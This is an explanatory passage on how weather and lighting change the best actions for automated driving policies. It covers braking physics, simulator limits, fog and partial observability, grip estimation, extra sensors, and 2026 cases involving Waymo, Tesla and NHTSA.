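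These results may not hold for control, where errors compound and small differences in position matter more. Results from the driving and robot experiments are mixed. Domain-adversarial training mostly did worse than plain imitation in the Oxford-to-CARLA test. Han and colleagues' aligned sampling clearly helped in new environments, but the baseline had neither strong augmentation nor a large pretrained encoder.

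Sun and colleagues tested the parts of SCPL separately, which allows a more direct comparison. On the control tasks with the hardest video backgrounds, the version with distorted images and consistent value estimates scored 733. Adding the penalty on inconsistent actions raised the score to 819, and then adding the prediction of rewards and representations raised it to 853. An explicit invariance term can therefore improve a policy that already uses augmentation. But Sun and colleagues were testing their own method, and they changed only the background.

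Neither SECANT nor SCPL settles whether a separate invariance term helps with changes in weather. SECANT, which had no such term, did better at sunset relative to the distance it drove in training conditions, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. A fair comparison would give every policy the same pretrained encoder, the same distorted images and the same amount of tuning, then train each one with and without the invariance term. The developers would have to choose the final versions without using sunset images, then test them at sunset.

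## When weather changes the task itself

Weather can make a car slide further, hide a pedestrian or change what other drivers do. The right action then depends on the weather, and a policy that ignores it lacks information it needs. The argument for ignoring the weather relies on the assumption that weather changes only the camera image.

### Braking distance and grip

When a car brakes as hard as its tyres allow, the road slows it with a force of μ times its weight. The number μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip. Dividing the force by the car's mass gives a deceleration of μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels out, so friction doesn't depend on the vehicle's mass, as Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola (2022), in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, point out. A car that slows steadily from speed v therefore needs a braking distance of

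d = v²/(2μg).

Grip also limits the speed on a bend. Following a bend of radius r takes a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which can't exceed μg.

| Grip μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed on a bend of 50 m radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 m | 67 km/h |
| 0.4 | 25 m | 50 km/h |
| 0.1 | 98 m | 25 km/h |

The distances leave out reaction time. A delay of half a second adds 7 metres in every row.

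Roads in ordinary rain have more grip than the second row shows. In *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, Müller and Müller report 2,080 hard-braking measurements around Berlin. Friction coefficients ranged from 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt and from 0.5 to 1.05 across dry, moist and wet roads, although the wider range applies only to the tyres they used. At a coefficient of 0.5, the car stops in 20 metres.

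Ice reduces friction far more. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola put the friction coefficient at about 0.8 on a dry road and 0.2 or less on thick, hard ice. Ice softened by salt probably stays above 0.4. *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing* (Zein, 2009) reports that Norway requires busy roads to return to at least 0.4 within a set time, but uses levels of 0.25 and 0.15 for quieter roads. At 0.15, the braking distance is 66 metres. These national figures were measured differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

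Suppose a policy has learned to brake 25 metres before a stationary car. It just stops in time at μ = 0.4, but at μ = 0.1 it hits the car at 43 km/h. To stop on that icy road within 14 metres, the distance it needs on a dry one, it would have to approach at 19 km/h. A policy that can't tell dry asphalt from ice must either drive that slowly on both or fail to stop in time on ice.

Camera images often show signs of a slippery road, such as snow at the roadside or a shiny surface, and an encoder trained to ignore the weather may discard them. But these signs are unreliable. A layer of ice 30 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs, can greatly reduce friction, and salted ice may look much like hard ice, which has half the grip. Even good images therefore provide only part of the information the car needs.

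Human drivers are also an unreliable guide. Zein cites an experiment by the Swedish National Road and Traffic Research Institute that concluded drivers are very poor at judging friction. A policy that imitates people on icy roads will copy speeds they chose with a poor sense of the grip.

### Simulated rain that leaves the road dry

Most of the driving experiments described so far could not reveal this problem because they took place in CARLA, where the weather settings alter only what the cameras record. *1st. World and client*, a page of CARLA's documentation for version 0.9.9, states that "Changes in the weather do not affect physics". The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios, repeats CARLA's descriptions of each setting. Rain and puddles affect only the colour camera, and wind moves the clouds and raindrops but not the car.

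An experimenter who wants a slippery road has to set the friction separately. CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* describes invisible boxes that change the friction of a vehicle's wheels while the vehicle is inside them.

In their tests of SCPL, Sun and colleagues list "slippery surfaces" among the features of the new weather. If they changed only the weather settings in a simulator version like 0.9.9, the surfaces looked slippery but gripped as well as they did at clear noon. Their theorem assumes that the training and test environments differ only in what the policy sees, so it would not apply to a road that was physically slippery.

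Weather in CARLA changes how the road looks but not how the car brakes, which makes it useful for studying invariance to appearance. It also guarantees the conclusion that a policy loses nothing by ignoring the weather. A policy trained there by trial and error can learn that rain never lengthens braking distance, and one that sensibly slows down in the wet will cover less ground and may score worse.

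Friction triggers would allow a more informative experiment with four conditions, in which the road looks either clear or icy and has either normal or low grip. A policy that copes with both appearances, but only when grip is normal, has learned only to ignore appearance. One that slows on every road that looks icy uses the visual warning, but slows unnecessarily when the grip is normal. The road that looks clear but has low grip represents black ice, which the policy can't detect from camera images and has to detect from how the car moves.

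### One picture, two possible roads

Fog and darkness can change the best action without changing the dynamics, because they hide part of the state. Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its surroundings exponentially with distance. One common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If that distance is 50 metres, a black car 100 metres away keeps 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of its contrast. This is less than one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image, assuming the scale is proportional to light. Camera noise would hide so small a difference, so images with and without the car are the same for practical purposes, and no encoder can tell them apart.

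Partial loss of information is more common. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a night-style edit hid about one pedestrian in ten from a detector.

The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It keeps the states, actions, dynamics and reward of an ordinary MDP but allows one observation to come from several states. This removes the block MDP's requirement that each image identify one state. The best action may now depend on earlier images and actions as well as the current image. A policy can summarise them in a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state. After action a and a new observation x', the belief in state s' becomes proportional to

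q(x' | s') Σ p(s' | s, a) × belief(s),

summed over the previous states s. The sum predicts where things should be now, and q(x' | s') corrects the prediction with the new image. A car that disappears into fog therefore stays in the belief even though it has left the picture.

The belief also depends on how well the camera can see. On a clear day, an image with no obstacle in it is strong evidence that the road is empty, but in fog it is weak evidence.

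A small example shows how this changes the best speed. A car on a road with μ = 0.7 takes half a second to react, so it needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h. It can see 100 metres in clear air but only 15 metres in fog. On one stretch in a hundred, a broken-down car blocks the lane. The reward for completing an empty stretch is 10 at 50 km/h and 6 at 30 km/h. The reward is 0 for stopping behind the broken-down car and −1,000 for hitting it. The table gives the average reward per stretch.

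| Speed | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| 30 km/h | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Slowing down is best only in fog, although the tyres, the road and the chance of an obstacle are the same in both columns. If one stretch in ten is foggy, a policy that ignores fog does best by driving at 50 km/h everywhere. It scores an average of 8.9 per stretch and has a collision on one foggy stretch in a hundred. A policy that responds to fog averages 9.5 and has no collisions. Knowing the weather therefore raises the average score by 0.6, whereas it made no difference under the block MDP's assumptions.

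The exact numbers are arbitrary, but with these values, 30 km/h is the better choice in fog whenever the chance of an unseen obstacle exceeds about 0.4%.

### Other people respond to the weather

Even a car with perfect grip and perfect vision would have to account for the weather, because weather changes how other road users behave. The next state s' includes the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians, so their behaviour is part of the dynamics p(s' | s, a). In heavy rain, traffic may slow down and pedestrians may run for shelter. Snow on the pavement can force people to walk in the road.

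Weather also affects how quickly other cars can stop. An automated car on winter tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.3 can stop from 50 km/h in 33 metres, while the car behind it, on worn tyres with a coefficient of 0.15, needs 66 metres. Braking hard for a minor hazard may be sensible in summer but may cause a rear-end collision on the same street in January.

Weather can also change the rules. French law lowers the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, and to 50 km/h when visibility falls below 50 metres. A reward that includes obeying the law therefore depends directly on the weather, even if tyre grip stays the same.

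These changes also affect recorded training data. Domain-adversarial training forces the features from different conditions to match, which would hide real differences in how people drive.

### Removing the glare but keeping the ice

The most direct fix is to make the policy ignore fewer of the effects of weather and lighting. Engineers can divide a condition into a part c, which affects the dynamics, the reward or how much the car can see, and a part b, which affects only appearance. Ice and thick fog belong to c, and the colour of the clouds belongs to b. A sunset can contribute to both, since its orange tint belongs to b and glare that hides a cyclist belongs to c.

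Some training methods are better than others at separating the weather differences a policy should ignore from those it needs to act on. Training an encoder so that a domain classifier cannot tell "dry" images from "icy" ones pushes the encoder to remove every difference between them, including signs of ice.

Replaying the same actions in each condition, as Han, Zheng and colleagues did in simulation, also fails, but because the same actions can lead to different states. Suppose two cars brake fully from 50 km/h for two seconds. On a road with μ = 0.7, the car travels 14 metres and almost stops. On ice with μ = 0.1, it travels 26 metres and is still moving at 43 km/h. The method would treat images from the two cars as showing the same state and train the encoder to give them the same representation.

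Methods that compare situations by their consequences have the right aim. The bisimulation metric places an icy road far from a dry one if braking leads to different results. Zhu and colleagues likewise count a variation as spurious only when it does not affect the best action. Their method, RePo, trains the representation to predict rewards and penalises it when a new image changes its prediction.

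Information about grip should pass this test. If skids lead to collisions, knowing that the road is icy helps the model predict the reward. It also helps the model predict what happens when the car brakes, which makes later images less surprising and reduces the penalty. But Zhu and colleagues tested the method with distractions such as televisions, so their results provide little evidence about ice. Training must also include roads where ice affects how the car handles. In a simulator whose weather never affects the physics, training would give a method of this kind no incentive to keep information about ice.

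### Estimating grip from the car's motion

A policy can also learn about grip from how the car responds. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced the hidden-parameter MDP, in which the dynamics p(s' | s, a, θ) depend on a parameter θ that is unknown but fixed for the length of a task. For a car, θ could be the friction coefficient μ. The car starts with a range of possible values, compares its actual motion with the motion expected under each, and chooses actions that suit the values that remain plausible.

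During full braking, the friction coefficient μ equals the deceleration divided by g. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola report that an ordinary mobile phone can measure μ in one very short braking, and that three phones gave nearly identical readings. An older kind of meter, which works from the change in speed, gave only about 0.48 where an accelerometer gave 0.80. Haavasoja's company develops friction-measuring systems, so he has an interest in the result.

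They also consider it enough for winter road maintenance to know the friction coefficient μ in steps of 0.1. For a driving policy, that precision is adequate on a road with good grip but dangerous on a slippery one. Mistaking a μ of 0.7 for 0.8 shortens the predicted braking distance from 14 to 12 metres, while mistaking 0.1 for 0.2 shortens it from 98 to 49 metres.

Gentle driving gives much less information about friction than full braking. If a car brakes at 2 m/s² without skidding, then μ is at least 0.2, but it could be 0.25 or 0.8. In the Berlin tests, Müller and Müller had drivers brake hard enough to activate the anti-lock system, but a car with passengers can't do that every few hundred metres. A measurement also covers only the road the car has already driven over. In one test drive at about −6 °C, Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola found slippery wheel tracks on one Finnish highway but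 not on the next.

A car can use weather data to estimate the road's friction coefficient, μ, before it brakes. Müller and Müller describe a procedure that combines the car's own readings, such as outside temperature and rain intensity, with data from weather and road stations to give a likely range for μ. Standard surveys of road surfaces are less useful. Measurements from a truck-mounted test wheel correlated only moderately with real braking (r = 0.61), and those from a pendulum device had almost no correlation with braking on dry roads (r = 0.07).

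*RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea of inferring conditions from motion to a four-legged robot. The training has two stages.

1. In simulation, a policy learns to walk while receiving a short vector that encodes the true friction, load, motor strength and other physical conditions.
2. A second network learns to predict that vector from about half a second of the robot's recent states and actions.

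The real robot has no access to the true conditions, so it relies on the second network's estimate, which it updates as it walks. In simulation, this adaptive policy succeeded more often than a policy trained across varied conditions without such an estimate. The policy without the estimate had to find a single way of walking for every surface, much as an invariant driving policy has to find one speed for every road.

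A walking robot tests the ground with every step, but a car cruising in a straight line barely tests it, so the success with walking robots may not carry over to cars. Imitation learning brings back the copycat problem, because the recent motion that reveals grip also reveals the driver's last actions. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using reinforcement learning and by training the second network to predict physical conditions rather than the next action.

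### Adding other sensors

When the camera image doesn't identify the state, a second sensor may supply the missing information. Two observations together can distinguish states that neither could alone, though each kind of sensor has its own weaknesses.

- Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It works in the dark, but fog droplets and snowflakes reflect the pulses too.
- Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Its picture is coarse and doesn't show painted lane markings.
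- Thermal cameras detect the heat that people and animals give off, which helps at night. Dense fog can still block it.

In the fog example, if a radar that detects 90% of broken-down cars shows nothing, the chance of an obstacle falls from 1% to about 0.1%. That is below the threshold of 0.4%, so 50 km/h becomes the better speed again. The radar must detect more than about 60% of broken-down cars to justify 50 km/h, or more than 96% if the penalty for a collision is 10,000 instead of 1,000. These figures ignore false alarms, which would make the radar less useful.

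Real recordings support the general idea. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) drove more than 10,000 km in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera that supplies its own light. They trained an object-detection network only on clear-weather data, then tested it in fog and snow. The network gives more weight to sensors whose current readings carry more information, and it detected objects better in bad weather than the alternatives they tested. This is domain generalisation, but it depends on responding to the weather, because the network has to detect that fog has degraded the camera before it can rely on other sensors. The study measured detection, so it doesn't show how much better a car would drive.

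CARLA could exaggerate the benefit of extra sensors because its rain settings affect only the colour camera and leave the simulated lidar unchanged.

Most of these sensors also provide little information about grip. An exception is an optical sensor that Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola mounted on a vehicle, which measures the layer of water, ice or snow on the road and calculates friction from it.

### Slowing down when the car can't tell

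If grip and visibility remain uncertain, the car can choose a speed that is safe for the worst plausible case. It has to be able to stop within the distance D that it can see, so with a reaction time t its speed must satisfy

vt + v²/(2μg) ≤ D.

The table gives the highest speeds that meet this condition with a reaction time of half a second.

| Distance the car can see | μ = 0.7 | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.1 |
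|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 122 km/h | 94 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 65 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 15 m | 41 km/h | 33 km/h | 18 km/h |

Fog and ice make each other more dangerous. When visibility is 50 metres, the French limit of 50 km/h leaves a wide margin on a dry road but is too fast on ice. The table also applies only to a stationary obstacle. An oncoming car would roughly double the distance needed.

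The experimental support for slowing down is only indirect. In the Oxford-to-CARLA tests, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method beat plain imitation in heavy fog while driving much more slowly, but the two methods were also trained differently.

Caution can also be dangerous. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde's policy braked for reflections and then stayed stopped, and a stationary car in fog is a hazard to the traffic behind it. The rule also works only if the car can detect that visibility is poor. If its network classifies fog as empty road, it will output a large D and the car will keep its speed.

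### What is left of the case for invariance

A narrower version of the original proof still holds. If each image identifies both the state s and the relevant part of the weather c, then the pair (s, c) can replace s in every step, and some policy that ignores b is still as good as any other. If the images leave s or c uncertain, the policy can act on its belief about the pair, and b still doesn't matter once that belief accounts for all the sensor data.

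This changes very little for a robot arm at a bench. A new lamp doesn't alter the fingers' grip or the weight of a cup, so almost all of the lighting belongs to b unless it leaves the scene too dark or removes a colour that the task depends on. For a car, the light's colour, the shape of the clouds and tree shadows still belong to b, and the large losses at sunset in CARLA show how much a policy can gain by ignoring them. Labels such as "rain" and "night" each cover some features that the car should ignore and others that should make it slow down, so a policy should not be made invariant to everything under the label.

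## Automated cars in snow, fog and darkness on public roads

A taxi company can keep its automated cars parked in bad weather, whereas an experimenter can test a driving policy in any weather. An automated vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. SAE J3016, an industry standard whose terms the US road-safety regulator uses, lists weather, light, place, time of day, and the kind of road and traffic among these conditions. One car's ODD might include the main streets of a single city, day and night, in dry weather and rain but not snow.

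The developer chooses the operational design domain (ODD), so it gives only indirect evidence of what a policy can do. A company may exclude fog because its cars drove badly in it, or because it hasn't tested them in fog yet.

If the weather changes during a trip and takes a driverless car outside its operational design domain (ODD), the car has to recognise this and stop somewhere safe. A driver-assistance system relies on the driver to take over, which works only if the driver realises in time that the system can no longer handle the conditions.

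### How Waymo prepares for snow

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) claims that the cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and describes four steps for extending this to snow.

1. Engineers divide snow into different conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and from slush to patches of ice. By October 2025, Waymo had recorded tens of thousands of miles of snowy driving in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
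2. They extend the existing driving system instead of building a separate one for winter. It uses cameras, radar and lidar, with heaters and an automatic cleaning system to keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip.
3. They test the system on public roads, on closed tracks where the cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation, which can reproduce events as rare as heavy snow in New Orleans.
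4. Once the system passes the company's safety checks, Waymo opens the service, with rules about when the cars may run in local conditions.

If Waymo's system works as the company describes, it keeps the information about snow that affects grip and adjusts how the car drives. The approach doesn't aim to make driving invariant to snow. It also isn't domain generalisation, because Waymo collects data in snow before it carries passengers in those conditions. This is all the company's own account, which gives no crash rates for snow and no figures for how often the software mistakes ice for a wet road.

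The snowy mileage is also small. A total under 100,000 miles is less than a thousandth of the more than 100 million driverless miles Waymo reports overall. If the snowy total were 50,000 miles without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash every 17,000 miles, at the 95% confidence level. Human drivers in the US average hundreds of thousands of miles between police-reported crashes.

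By November 2026, both Waymo and Tesla had cars on the streets of Detroit, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Henry Payne, a motoring columnist interviewed for that report, expects the changing weather there to show how well the two systems perform outside the warmer places where they have mostly operated. Waymo also plans to expand to Toronto. Experts interviewed by Hughes (2026) in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* think the problem of snow can be solved, but that this will take more training data and time. Both reports date from before the winter, so neither includes results from it.

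### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Its system detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. Waymo reported this in a recall notice to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio during severe weather.

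Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the ODD, using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It also suspended service in the city. When Transport Topics (2026) reported on the recall in May, the cars were driving there again but weren't yet carrying customers. The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the notice.

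A policy that paid less attention to the weather would not have prevented this failure. The car detected the water, and slowing down is sensible on a wet road, but a car should stop for deep water. Waymo left the cause field in the notice blank, so outsiders can't tell whether a learned network or a hand-written rule was responsible.

The temporary fix will also affect the fleet's later safety record. If the cars avoid roads that may flood, they should have fewer accidents in floods even if the driving software hasn't improved.

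### Tesla's night hours in Austin

Tesla's Robotaxi service relies on cameras. On 3 October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the service in Austin still closed at 11 p.m. mainly because Tesla had to make sure the cars don't hit pets after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac" (post reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*).

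The closing time had already changed several times. The table combines Lambert's report with three weaker sources: Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026), from a vendor's blog; TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Cybercab ad Austin*, from an Italian technology site; and Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026), from a French site for Tesla enthusiasts.

| Date | Closing time in Austin |
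|---|---|
| June 2025 (launch) | Midnight |
| September 2025 | 2 a.m. |
| August 2026 | 10 p.m. |
| Early October 2026 | 11 p.m. |
| Later in autumn 2026 | Midnight |
| 12 November 2026 | None (open all night) |

Basenor links the August cut to Tesla's wish for fewer rides with a human supervisor, and TecnoAndroid credits the move to 11 p.m. to the arrival of more than a hundred new cars. These explanations suggest that the closing time doesn't depend only on how well the cars see in the dark. If it did, the driving policy would have got worse in August and then improved rapidly.

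All-night service began less than six weeks after Musk's post. According to the Indian news outlet Amar Ujala (2026), it followed a software upgrade, so a better driving policy may be part of the reason. The report includes no test results for small animals, however. Tesla Mag points out that Tesla had not disclosed how many cars would run at night or whether all would operate without staff on board.

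Lambert argues that lidar, which works in the dark, would solve the problem. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* notes that Waymo's newest system has four lidar sensors, six radar sensors and 13 cameras, and that its fleet already runs around the clock. But Gizmodo reported that a Waymo car also appears to have run over and killed a cat one night in San Francisco. Lidar therefore doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid a small animal, though a single death doesn't show whether the sensors missed the cat or the car failed to react in time.

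### The investigation into glare, fog and dust

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to car owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a second stage, an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way after a crash that October.

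NHTSA suspects a defect in the FSD program that should warn the driver when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the program failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes of this kind, and in all of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

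Tesla began work on an improved version of the program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also believed that gaps in Tesla's data may have left some crashes unreported, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

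In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The letter defines reduced visibility as a condition that the car can't clear for itself. It gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may handle, so the investigation is not a general test of FSD at night or in rain.

NHTSA asked how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train the warning program. The answers could show whether the program failed because Tesla had trained it on too few such images. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A driver may react late because the alert came late or was easy to miss.

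In the letter, NHTSA also asked whether some of Tesla's public claims are accurate. Musk had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla had written that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon counting", a method of reading the camera sensors that it said removed the effect of glare. NHTSA asked for test results and a list of the cars that have it.

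Calculating a crash rate for FSD in fog requires the distance that FSD has driven in fog. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not show that this rate is low, because most of those cars were probably driving in clear weather most of the time, often without FSD. NHTSA requested total distances for each month, driving mode and model, but not for each kind of weather, so even complete answers would not provide the rate.

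### The 2024 comparison of crashes at dawn and dusk

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) used records of 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,133 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It matched crashes from the two groups and estimated how strongly each circumstance was associated with the automated group. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk and 1.98 for turning. The analysis favoured the automated vehicles in most other comparable situations.

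The first figure seems to fit simulated policies' losses at sunset. But unlike a typical medical case-control study, where the cases have a disease and the controls don't, this one included only vehicles that had crashed. The odds ratio therefore compares how the two groups' crashes divide between dusk and other times. It does not show that an automated car is five times as likely to crash at dusk as a human driver.

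Suppose human drivers and automated cars drive the same distance, with the same share of it at dawn and dusk, and have the following numbers of crashes.

| | Dawn or dusk | Other light |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 100 |
| Automated cars | 10 | 20 |

The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are 10 to 20 for the automated cars and 10 to 100 for the human drivers, so the odds ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Yet the automated cars are as safe as the human drivers at dawn and dusk and five times safer at other times. An odds ratio near 5 could also arise if the automated cars did a much larger share of their driving at dawn and dusk than the human drivers did.

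Companies testing automated cars have had to report even minor collisions, which human drivers often don't report. This difference would distort the odds ratio if drivers were less likely to report minor crashes at dusk than at other times. The study also combined driverless systems with driver assistance, where a human is supposed to prevent the crash.

More recent studies include the distance driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, studied 56.7 million miles of driverless travel and found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo. Their comparison groups crashes by type, such as those at junctions or with pedestrians, rather than by lighting, so it can't be used to test the result for dusk.

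### What a fleet's record measures besides the policy

Suppose two taxi fleets use the same driving policy, which has one crash per million kilometres in clear weather and ten in snow. The first fleet does 5% of its driving in snow and averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million kilometres. The second suspends service when it snows and averages 1.0, which is 31% lower even though its policy is no better at driving in snow.

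Comparing only kilometres driven in snow would not fully solve this problem. A company may run its cars in light snow on cleared main roads but take them off the road in a blizzard, or choose routes that avoid steep hills. Its record in snow would then reflect the easier kinds of snow and road.

A car's performance in bad weather also depends on more than its learned policy. A Waymo car in fog may avoid an obstacle because radar detected it, even if the camera image was useless. A detailed map can help a car stay in a lane whose markings lie under snow. Waymo's cars can also contact remote staff when the software can't interpret a scene. If a worker confirms that a lane is closed and the car goes around it, the trip counts as a success even though it relied on human help.

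The driver has a similar effect with FSD, because a careful owner who takes over at the first sign of fog prevents crashes that the policy might have had. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any point from 15 seconds before it began, so it leaves out a crash 20 seconds after the driver takes over, even if FSD had brought the car into danger. Crashes can also be wrongly attributed to FSD. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but according to Digital Trends they had not confirmed that it was active at impact.

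Operators could make their records much more informative by publishing distances, crashes and requests for remote help separately for each kind of weather and light, along with the hours when they suspended service. Comparing the same streets in different conditions would remove some of the effect of route choice. To isolate the policy's effect, a company would also have to change only the driving software and keep the sensors, maps and remote help the same. It could do this in a closed-loop simulation built from its own recordings of snow and fog, then check a sample of the results on a test track.
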